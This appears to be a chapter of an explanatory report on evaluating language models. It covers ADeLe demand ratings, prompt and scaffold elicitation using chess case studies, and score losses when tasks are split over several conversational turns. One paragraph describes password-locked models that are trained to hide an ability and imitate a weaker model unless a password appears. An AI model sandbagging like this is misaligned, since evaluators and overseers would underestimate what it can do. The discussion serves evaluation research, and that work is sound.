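ADeLe (annotated demand levels) predicts whether answers will be correct, without using votes. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb,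 each step up should make a question about ten times harder, meaning that a tenth as many people could answer it.

A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question by following a written guide for each scale. Zhou and colleagues had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and found that it agreed well with a panel of five people. The ratings show that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it tests. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but attention was the only one of the 18 demands that was both substantial and varied across its questions.

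To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%. For a single scale, the idea is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (demand − ability)))

where s sets how steep the curve is. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If s were 1, it would have a 91% chance on a question at level 2 and a 33% chance at level 5. Its plain score on these questions was 62%, which would fall below 40% if someone filled the test with copies of the hardest ones. The ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

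Comparing all of a model's abilities with all of a task's demands can explain odd results. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek has abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It gets 90.5% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems that typically demand 2 or less on each scale. It gets only 13.3% on the harder version of a mathematical olympiad benchmark, where the demands are around 4 or 5. Someone who knew only the GSM8K score, labelled "mathematical reasoning", could have predicted the olympiad score badly.

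For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each model on that model's own right and wrong answers, rather than comparing the two profiles directly. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split questions by their ratings, for example by whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. Each tree estimates the chance of success from how the model did on similar questions, and the forest averages these estimates. The predictor also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck.

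The researchers report the predictor's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over 15 models, AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. The predicted chances differed from the real success rates by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

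These are good results, but for a slightly different question from the buyer's. Much of the score probably comes from telling easy kinds of question from hard ones. Two hundred requests for a termination date would make similar demands, so the predictor would have fewer differences to use. The researchers also evaluated the predictions for each model separately, and did not test how often the predictions identify the better of two closely matched models on a new task. A small average gap across many questions doesn't rule out a large one on a particular task.

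ADeLe's questions also differ from many chat requests, because Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones. The 15 models are also old. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, did so well at level 5 that the researchers had to estimate some abilities by extending the curve beyond the top of the scale, and they acknowledge that the set has very few questions above that level. Today's leading models would probably get most of the current questions right, so a predictor would have few failures to learn from. The ADeLe Team says much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed version 1.0, and it is asking other researchers to help build new versions.

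### When it is cheaper to test the task itself

The methods need quite different things from someone with a new task.

| Method | What a new task requires | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Marked results from about 12 models | Other models' scores |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | 100–250 prompts, no answers | Votes |
| ADeLe | Ratings of each question on 18 scales, plus each model's results on the ADeLe questions | Chance of a correct answer |
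| Direct test | An answer key and a run of each candidate | Nothing beyond the task, but it measures the score itself |

Suppose a company is considering five models for finding termination dates in contracts. Factor analysis would require it to test more than those five on the task. Prompt-to-Leaderboard would need no marking, but the published version has no coefficient for any model released after its training, and it would predict which answers people prefer rather than which dates are correct. With ADeLe, a language model would have to read each contract 18 times to rate its demands, while the five candidates could each read it once and answer. Every candidate would also need results on the ADeLe questions. Small, well-chosen sets of questions can reduce this testing, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose them.

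The main expense of a direct test is the answer key, but a small one can be enough. If models' scores on the task have a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of 0.20 from factor analysis means a typical miss of about 4.5 points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a test on 50 contracts has a typical random error of 4.2 points. At five minutes per contract, a lawyer could write the key for those 50 contracts in about four hours. The larger error that Maimon and colleagues found for newer models, up to 0.42, would mean a typical miss of up to 6.5 points, no better than a test on about 20 contracts.

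A direct test also covers things that the broad benchmarks may have left out, and no method of breaking down benchmark results can recover information about something the benchmarks never tested. Bohacek and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active inside a model as it processed ten common benchmarks. They found 314 concepts that the benchmarks did not cover at all, including some legal concepts. Their method is meant for finding gaps, not for forecasting scores.

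Prediction becomes more useful when right answers are very expensive to get, or when an organisation has hundreds of tasks and can't write an answer key for each. It can also pick out the individual cases where a model is likely to fail, which an average from a direct test can't do. If a reliable ADeLe predictor existed for the company's chosen model, the company could send the contracts with the lowest predicted chances of success to a lawyer and let the model handle the rest.

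## How much single-task ability does an ordinary chat prompt leave out?

A company that tests five models on 50 contracts still has to choose a prompt. If a model finds 40 of the 50 termination dates after a one-line request, the company knows roughly how well the model does with that request, but not whether it would have found the other ten with a clearer one.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a system's best performance, and this company could do more of it in four ways. It could improve the prompt, for instance by defining "termination date" and adding three worked examples. It could use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps, so that the model can search the contract and check its own answer. It could pay for more computing time, so that the model reasons for longer or answers several times. Or it could train the model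 further on contracts that its lawyers have already marked. Better prompts and longer reasoning don't change the model, so they can only draw on what it has already learned, while further training can also teach it something new.

A good result shows that a system can do the task, provided the model hasn't seen the answers and the test is large enough to rule out luck, but a bad result may mean either that the system can't do it or that the tester set it up badly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 paper, describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone who tried one in a chat window without the password would underestimate it. Ordinary models have no password, but a change of format once had almost the same effect in chess.

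### A strong chess player with a weak chat version

In 2023 ChatGPT was known as a comically bad chess player. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes popular videos of it confidently making illegal moves, but points out that it played at an Elo rating of around 1000 when prompted correctly (chess Elo ratings use the same 400-point formula as Arena ratings). Slatton (2023) tried to build a bot of about that strength with GPT-4 and failed. Even with detailed prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 lost badly to a chess engine on its shallowest search setting.

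In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and Slatton estimated its chess rating at about 1800. It readily beat level 4 of the chess engine Stockfish, which Slatton rated at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, which Slatton rated at 2000. It was a completion model, which continues a text instead of replying to a message. OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, so it wasn't a base model.

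*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains how to make a language model play chess. A program writes out the game so far in PGN, the standard notation for chess games, under a heading that names two of the best players in history. The model then predicts how the record continues. If the record ends with White's first move, e4, the model adds e5, a standard reply. The program adds White's next move and prompts the model again. The model made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. GPT-4 could not get through a game against Carlini without making several.

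Carlini's other experiments help explain why the format matters so much. The model was predicting text, and most published games are good ones, so the most likely next move is usually a good move. But when Carlini started a game with a joke opening, in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its king too, as human opponents often do. Carlini also gave the model puzzle positions preceded by legal but absurd moves that led to the same position. It did only half as well, although the best move was the same. The absurd moves may have led it to predict the moves of weak players, or it may have lost track of the board.

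A missing space in the prompt could also cause an error. In one game the opponent castled on the king's side, written O-O, and the model continued with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to O-O-O, castling on the other side. A tester who hadn't looked at the output would have counted this as a chess error. Carlini fixed it by adding a space after the move.

### Why the chat models played badly

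In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight played a range of language models against the chess engine Stockfish and found that the same completion model was still far better than the rest. Dynomight considered several explanations, including that chat training had destroyed the ability to play chess, that this model had been trained on more chess games, and that its architecture suited chess.

*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises the follow-up experiments, which count against the first explanation. Two changes to the prompt made GPT-4o, a chat model, almost as good as the completion model. One added three examples of inputs with valid replies. The other had GPT-4o repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own, so that it wrote out a game record and then continued it. Chat training had evidently made the ability harder to reach but had not removed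 it.

Only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess, probably because of their training data. According to an OpenAI paper that Willison cites, GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Prompts like Dynomight's may do little to improve the play of a model trained on few such games.

It is hard to predict which changes will help. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* compared many ways of asking the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo for the next chess move. Among the prompts that almost always produced a move in valid notation, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. For the completion model, it was 0.25% or less. Repeating the instruction at the end of the message helped a lot, but adding examples of correctly written moves, such as "Bb3", made the model much worse. Dynomight's examples had helped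 GPT-4o, perhaps because they paired each input with a suitable reply instead of only showing the notation.

The researchers then trained the chat model on good moves, using each prompt format in turn. Training largely removed the differences between wordings. But models trained on games written as one block of text still made fewer illegal moves than models trained on games split into alternating chat messages, and none of them matched the completion model. The study covers one old model and one game, and more training might have closed the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training on a task always brings out a model's best performance.

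### Playing chess through a conversation

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in a conversational format. According to its *LLM Chess* leaderboard, the project began in 2024 with an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Saplin reported on an early version of the project's page that no language model had won a game against this opponent, and concluded that such models "cannot actually play chess".

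In the 2025 version, each move is a new conversation in which the model can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It isn't told the earlier moves. If it takes ten turns without moving, or gives three invalid replies in one turn, it loses the game. Each model played 30 games as Black against the random player, and its score counted a draw as half a win:

score = (wins + ½ × draws) / games

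Of the 44 models in the main comparison, only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored above 50%. The other models won 0.7% of their games on average. They lost 71.9% of games by breaking the rules of the conversation and only 2.8% by checkmate, so their win rate shows almost nothing about how well they play chess.

Some failures did seem to come from weak chess. GPT-4o followed the conversation's rules in every game but still drew 90% of them, mostly by reaching the move limit. It could survive against a random player but hardly ever forced checkmate.

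Kolasani and colleagues then varied the set-up for two reasoning models, each at its lowest effort setting. In the table, FEN is a one-line code for a chess position.

| Set-up | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Legal moves always shown | 93.3% | 68.3% |
| Board and legal moves always shown, so the model only has to move | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board written in FEN | 95.0% | 63.3% |
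| Earlier moves added | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| No list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |

Removing two steps from the conversation raised o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 96.7%, against the same opponent and at the same effort setting. Over 30 games, a score near 70% typically has a random error of up to 8 points, so the 23-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of Grok's gains are small enough to be due to chance. Without the list of legal moves, Grok's score dropped 25 points, while o4-mini's, if anything, improved.

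Kolasani and colleagues reasonably interpret these swings as a lack of robustness in the models' reasoning. The swings also show that the comparison between the two models depends heavily on the set-up. o4-mini leads by 50 points with no list of legal moves, but by less than 2 with the earlier moves added.

Better formats would not have fixed every weakness. *CHESSQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested models on 3,500 separate questions, ranging from which moves a piece could legally make to which comment best described a position. None required a long conversation, yet the models of the time showed weaknesses in all five categories of question.

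### More computing time

Reasoning for longer helps at chess, as it does in mathematics. In LLM CHESS, raising the effort setting from low to high improved scores by up to 20 points. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. Running copies in parallel helped less. When three low-effort copies proposed moves and a medium-effort copy decided, they did slightly better than one medium-effort copy alone, but using five proposers was slightly worse than using three.

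Kolasani and colleagues rated models by their play against an engine of adjustable strength. The best was o3 at low effort, with an Elo of 758, just above the average player on Chess.com. Models have improved a lot since then. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a list calibrated to a different chess site, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 2243 in November 2026, though from only 13 games, and GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 from 61 games. These ratings are not directly comparable with the older ones, since o3 is rated 1334 on this list.

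The same list has ratings for several models at different effort settings.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1758 | 2025 | 2124 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 |

By the Elo formula, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort should score about 89% against itself at low effort. GPT-5.5's rating did not rise with effort, and its apparent decline could be chance. A player that moves at random is rated 400 on this list, and GPT-5.5 at high effort did no better. Gemini 4 Argon's low-effort rating is based on five games and its high-effort rating on six, so the size of its improvement is very uncertain.

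The best model on the list that doesn't use reasoning is still gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, more than three years after its release. It is rated 1643, while its chat counterpart, gpt-3.5-turbo, is rated −500 and made a legal move at the first attempt only 47.8% of the time. GPT-4o is rated −53, even though Dynomight's prompts had made a version of it nearly as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The list doesn't give its prompts, so each rating describes a model together with an unknown set-up, and a low rating is weak evidence that the model can't play.

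Computing time is also expensive. A game by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct costs about 4 cents, and one by GPT-6 Astra at high effort costs at least $1.58. Another leaderboard ranks the two ways of playing, continuation and reasoning, separately. According to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Gemini 3 Pro led the continuation ranking in April 2026 with a score of 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led the reasoning ranking with 1869.

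### Tools and scaffolds

The clearest measurement of what a scaffold can add comes from software. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real programming problems described earlier, with a deliberately simple scaffold. The model could run commands, run Python code and edit files, and had at most 50 messages per problem. It solved about 33% of the problems (about 165). With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2% (311).

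Tools explain only part of this difference. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds usually also use more computing time and include knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. A company with similar problems could copy all of this, but one with a different kind of task would have to develop its own version.

These scores are dated, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model and OpenAI's audit has since found that many of the benchmark's tests reject working solutions. The comparison still matters when reading old results, because anyone who saw only the 33% score would have badly underestimated what the model could do. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

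### Training a specialist

Further training can make a small model competitive with much larger ones on a single task. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-8B, which ranked almost last among the models they tested. They trained it on conversations about chess, then on selected games from their own competition, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on Stockfish's assessments of its moves. When given the legal moves, the trained version ranked above all the other models that didn't use extended reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also improved at coding, mathematics and logic, so it had learned more than how to do well on one test.

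Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained another chess model, ChessLLM, and report a rating of 1788 in matches against Stockfish. The model could sample ten times, so the rating reflects both training and computing time.

The specialist in ChessArena was still a modest player. No model there beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur. General models have since passed that level without their users training them for chess. By November 2026, the Lichess list had 20 language-model entries rated above Maia-1100, some of them the same model at different effort settings.

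A general chat model can also outscore a specialist with little adaptation. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compared models at sorting 300 patients' messages into four levels of urgency. The specialist was BioBERT, a small model trained first on biomedical text and then on 700 labelled messages. Its strongest competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, received instructions and 12 examples in its prompt. The models were scored on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four levels and so gives rare emergencies as much weight as common minor complaints. Claude scored 0.475 and BioBERT 0.378, though their confidence intervals overlapped.

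BioBERT was trained on poor labels, however. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote all 700 of them, and nobody corrected them. When two researchers checked Sonnet's labels for the 300 test messages, they changed 38%. BioBERT probably learned many of Sonnet's mistakes, and might have won if a clinician had written the 700 labels. So this result is most relevant to an organisation that has no expert labels and can check only a dozen examples. For that organisation, prompting a general model is the sensible first attempt.

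Training for one goal can also damage other abilities, as with the RSI Arena model that gained votes but mostly stopped ending its answers in the required form. PostTrainBench (2026) gives agents a narrower job than RSI Arena does, which is to train a model for one benchmark they know in advance. This is closer to what a company would do for its own task, but knowing the benchmark also makes it easier to train for the test itself.

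### How much effort is fair?

Some people object that heavy elicitation measures the engineers' work more than the model's ability. The scaffold results partly support them. Pimpale and colleagues expected a much smaller gap between simple and optimised set-ups on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and thought this was probably because people had put far less work into optimising for it. A model may therefore score higher on a popular benchmark partly because more engineers have worked on it. Tools make it even harder to isolate the model's ability. A language model that can consult Stockfish will play superb chess, which is fine for someone who wants good moves but doesn't show how well the model plays on its own.

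Trying many prompts also risks overfitting. Picking the best one inflates its score, just as picking the best of many private versions inflates an Arena rating. If the company tries 20 prompts on its 50 contracts, and each would really find 80% of the dates, the best could appear to find about 91%. The company can avoid this by choosing its prompt on one set of contracts and scoring it on another that it hasn't used.

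The right amount of elicitation depends on what the tester wants to know. If a company's staff will type one-line requests, it should test one-line requests, even if a specialist's prompt would get a better score. If an engineer will spend a week building the system, the company should spend some of that time on each leading model before choosing one. Using an identical prompt for every model can be unfair, because the LLM CHESS results show that one format can suit one model and handicap another.

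Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to estimate its best performance, because an attacker may put in far more work than an ordinary user. A strong test result is informative no matter how much engineering it took. A weak result is only partly reassuring, even if the testers fine-tuned the model, because an attacker may find a format they never tried.

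## Does a task score hold when the task is given over several turns?

Most single-task tests put everything the model needs into one prompt, but in ordinary use people often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Scores usually fall when researchers give models a task this way. The average drop was 39% in the experiment that most later studies build on. Newer models appear to lose less, and in some studies much of the loss comes from rewording or harder questions rather than from the conversation itself.

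### One problem, given three ways

Earlier multi-turn tests, such as MT-Bench, mostly used follow-up requests that a judge could score separately. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) instead took tasks from existing single-task tests and split each one into pieces ("shards"). They could then compare results on the same task, with the same right answer, when it was given in one message and over several.

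One of their problems comes from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take Jay to have 60? Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

In the full condition, the model gets the original problem in one message. In the concatenated condition, it also gets one message, but the problem is split into a list of five shards. In the split condition, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Over the next four turns, the user mentions that the fight is with Jay's sister, that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that the target is 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

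Comparing the full and concatenated scores shows how much rewording the problem lowers the score, since the information and the number of messages stay the same. Comparing the concatenated and split scores shows how much spreading the information over several turns lowers it.

In the split condition, a model knows the rate and the target after four messages, so it may answer "3 hours". When the user mentions melting, the model may just add the 1.2 hours needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in those 3 hours. The resulting answer of 4.2 hours is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

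A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole list of shards, and it chooses and rewords the one that best fits the conversation so far. The model under test gets no warning that more information is coming. The conversation stops as soon as the model gives a right answer, so models get several attempts in the split condition and only one in the others. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations and judged that simulator errors had spoiled only about 2% of them.

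### A loss of 39%

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds. They ran each task ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every kind of task in the split condition, and scores fell by an average of 39%. In the concatenated condition, models kept 95.1% of their full score, so rewording explains little of the loss. The table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the experiment.

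| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The 39% is an average of relative losses, not of percentage-point drops. Gemini's mathematics score, for example, fell by 26 points, or 29%. Across the six tasks, Gemini lost 35.5%, only slightly less than the 37.5% lost by the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the other models.

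In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received the whole document at once. Each new sentence only adds to a translation, whereas a new fact in the snowball problem can change the whole answer. Laban and colleagues therefore expect large losses mainly when a model has to produce something complex and each requirement affects all of it. Splitting should do less harm when the model has to find a termination date in a contract that is already in the prompt, unless the user later mentions that the parties have amended the contract.

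### Best runs and typical runs

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to inconsistency. For each task, they measured the model's best-case ability, which they call aptitude, as the 90th percentile of its ten scores. They measured its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Two models can both average 60% on the same ten tasks but differ in aptitude and unreliability. If one always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If the other solves each of nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last one, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

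When tasks were split over several turns instead of given in full, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A typical model's best and worst runs on the same split task were about 50 points apart.

However, the definition makes the loss of ability look small. If a model goes from solving a task in all ten pass-or-fail runs to solving it in only two, its aptitude score stays the same and the whole drop counts as unreliability, though most users would say the model had become much worse at the task. The distinction between aptitude and unreliability is still useful to someone who can try again, because a model that sometimes succeeds may do so in a new conversation.

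Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, does not fix unreliability in the split condition. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition. In the split condition, unreliability stayed at about 30 even when both GPT-4o and the simulated user had a temperature of 0. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a one-word difference in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

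### Answering too early and building on mistakes

Laban and colleagues propose four causes. Models answer before they have enough information, filling the gaps with assumptions. They rely too heavily on their earlier answers. They also give too much weight to the first and last turns, and they write long replies whose assumptions they may later confuse with the user's requirements. Long replies might explain why reasoning didn't help, since the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average.

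In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which the task had been split over several turns, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points over 2,973 conversations, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting in that study.

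The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on commands for other software but fell by 13.3 points on code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain work worth keeping. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures, though some of these results would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had clearly lowered the score. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final answer. So models build on their own mistakes, but deleting everything they have written also removes useful work.

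### How much do newer models lose?

The same September 2026 study repeated the comparison between full and split tasks with five models. When tasks were split, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on full tasks, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the fewest points.

GPT-4o was tested in both experiments. It lost about 28 points on average in the 2025 experiment and 19.3 in the newer one, so differences in settings and scoring matter a great deal. The gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.7-point loss and the older figures therefore can't be credited entirely to the model. Under the same conditions, Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, which is real progress but far from a solution. Neither this study nor the next one covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

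Many assistants also rely on a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and passes relevant passages to the model. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that each require combining several facts across several turns. They tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with seven search methods and without search. When the search used everything the user had said so far, splitting the questions reduced answer quality by 11.7% on average, or 5.1 points on a 100-point F1 scale. Unreliability rose by 47%.

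One model, Gemma-4-31B, scored almost as well on average when questions were split over several turns (43.6) as when they were given in full (44.3). Llama 3.3 70B led it by 5 points on full questions, but the two were almost level on split ones. Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its best runs improved while its worst runs got worse, a change that the average score doesn't show.

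The concatenated condition suggests that the 5.1-point loss came from rewording the question, not from spreading it over several turns. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered the score by 5.8 points, much more than in the 2025 experiment, and spreading the question over several turns raised it by 0.6. Keyword search was especially sensitive, losing 11.7 points to rewording and then regaining 5.2 when each turn gave it another chance to search. Each turn also gave the model another chance to answer, and Handa and Azad counted the best attempt in each conversation.

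Better searching would not remove the whole loss, however. In about a quarter of the paired conversations, the system found every necessary passage for both the full and the split question, but the split version still scored 11.6 points lower (62.1 compared with 73.7).

### Follow-up questions in medicine

Real follow-up questions can be harder than the first, so a falling score is difficult to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. Each model answered the patient's questions in order, and an LLM judge compared its answers with the physicians'. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3.

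Munnangi and Savage tested whether the models' own mistakes caused the decline in scores by replacing the models' earlier answers with the physicians'. GPT-5's score on the third question fell to 50.0, and only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder questions.

GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a fully correct one. Munnangi and Savage interpret this as one error leading to another, but it could also mean that some conversations are difficult throughout.

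*Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) kept the question the same but spread the answer options over several turns. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. In each later turn, it saw another wrong option and had to keep its answer or switch. On three sets of medical questions, the 17 models scored an average of 13 to 18 points lower, depending on the set, than when they saw all the options at once. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points.

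GPT-5.2 was less consistent when every option was wrong and it had to keep choosing "none of the above". It did so through the final turn on 69.5% of questions in one set and on about 49% in the other two. Guo and colleagues describe this as a loss of 21 to 35 points, but the size of the loss is doubtful because the single-prompt scores they use for comparison are identical to those for questions that include the right answer.

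After correctly rejecting the first option, GPT-5.2 accepted the next one 89–93% of the time when it was right and 4–21% of the time when it was wrong, so it was not simply giving in to the user. GPT-4o accepted wrong options 15–53% of the time.

### Asking for what is missing

When a request is incomplete, the best reply is often a question. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) asked models to decide whether Minnesota's rules require a hospital to report an incident. The models could question a simulated information provider before giving a verdict, and the benchmark tested this questioning skill separately from classification.

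Language models wrote the 5,074 cases from rules that people had checked. Of these, 3,455 contain all the necessary facts and 1,362 leave out a deciding fact. In the remaining 257, the rules themselves are ambiguous, so the right verdict is "uncertain". Two patient safety experts agreed with the answer key on 87 of the 90 cases they reviewed. The table gives each model's accuracy on the three groups and how often it asked no questions when a fact was missing.

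| Model | Complete | Fact missing | Rules ambiguous | Asked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 77.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-5 scores less than a point below GPT-5.5 on complete cases. On ambiguous cases it scores almost 59 points lower, mostly because it declares incidents reportable when it should leave the decision to a person. A test made up only of complete cases would not have shown this larger gap.

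Accuracy on the cases with a missing fact also overstates how well a model handles them. GPT-5 asked nothing in 26.2% of these cases but gave the wrong verdict in only 11.3%, so in at least 14.9% it gave the right verdict without asking for the fact that decides it. The real job is probably harder too, since the simulated provider always has the missing fact and a hospital's records may not.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

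The main objection to the splitting method is that few people would explain a sum in five messages. The first message in the snowball problem contains only one of the five shards, but real users reveal 56% of their task in the first turn, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). Language models that play the user without a one-shard limit tend to reveal much more than 56% in the first turn. Real users also needed only 34 words for each part of the task, 40% fewer than any simulator in the comparison.

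The five-message format is artificial. Laban and colleagues anticipated this objection and split 31 tasks into two to eight shards. Even with two shards, a more natural format, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable, though this result may not extend beyond these two older models.

Other simplifications make the simulation easier than real life. The simulated user eventually supplies every requirement, never gives up and never asks for something impossible. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people asked to relay a complete task through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. They believe their results probably underestimate the real loss. But a real user might point out a wrong answer, while the simulated user only supplies the next shard, so it is uncertain whether the results underestimate or overestimate the loss. Researchers have begun to add more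 difficult behaviour. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), for example, extends the method to users who revise an earlier requirement.

An LLM judge is a poor way to check whether a simulated user is realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for a set of reference dialogues. The simulated conversations were longer and the users more cooperative, both of which the judge rewarded.

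### Restating the request and other remedies

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating information on four of their tasks. In the first, the user restates everything in one extra turn at the end. In the second, the user repeats all their earlier messages in each new one.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split | 50.4 | 59.1 |
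| Split, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Split, earlier messages repeated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovers about half of the loss. The same list of shards works far better as the first message of a new conversation (the concatenated condition), so the earlier exchange evidently still lowers the score. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new chat. This is sensible advice, but the researchers had checked the lists in the experiment, and a model that has already made mistaken assumptions may include them in its summary.

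With retrieval, how much restating helps depends on the search method. Handa and Azad found that restating everything at the end recovered 92–123% of the loss for three methods that first pick out names or keywords from the request, but only 7–39% for the four that search with the request's own wording.

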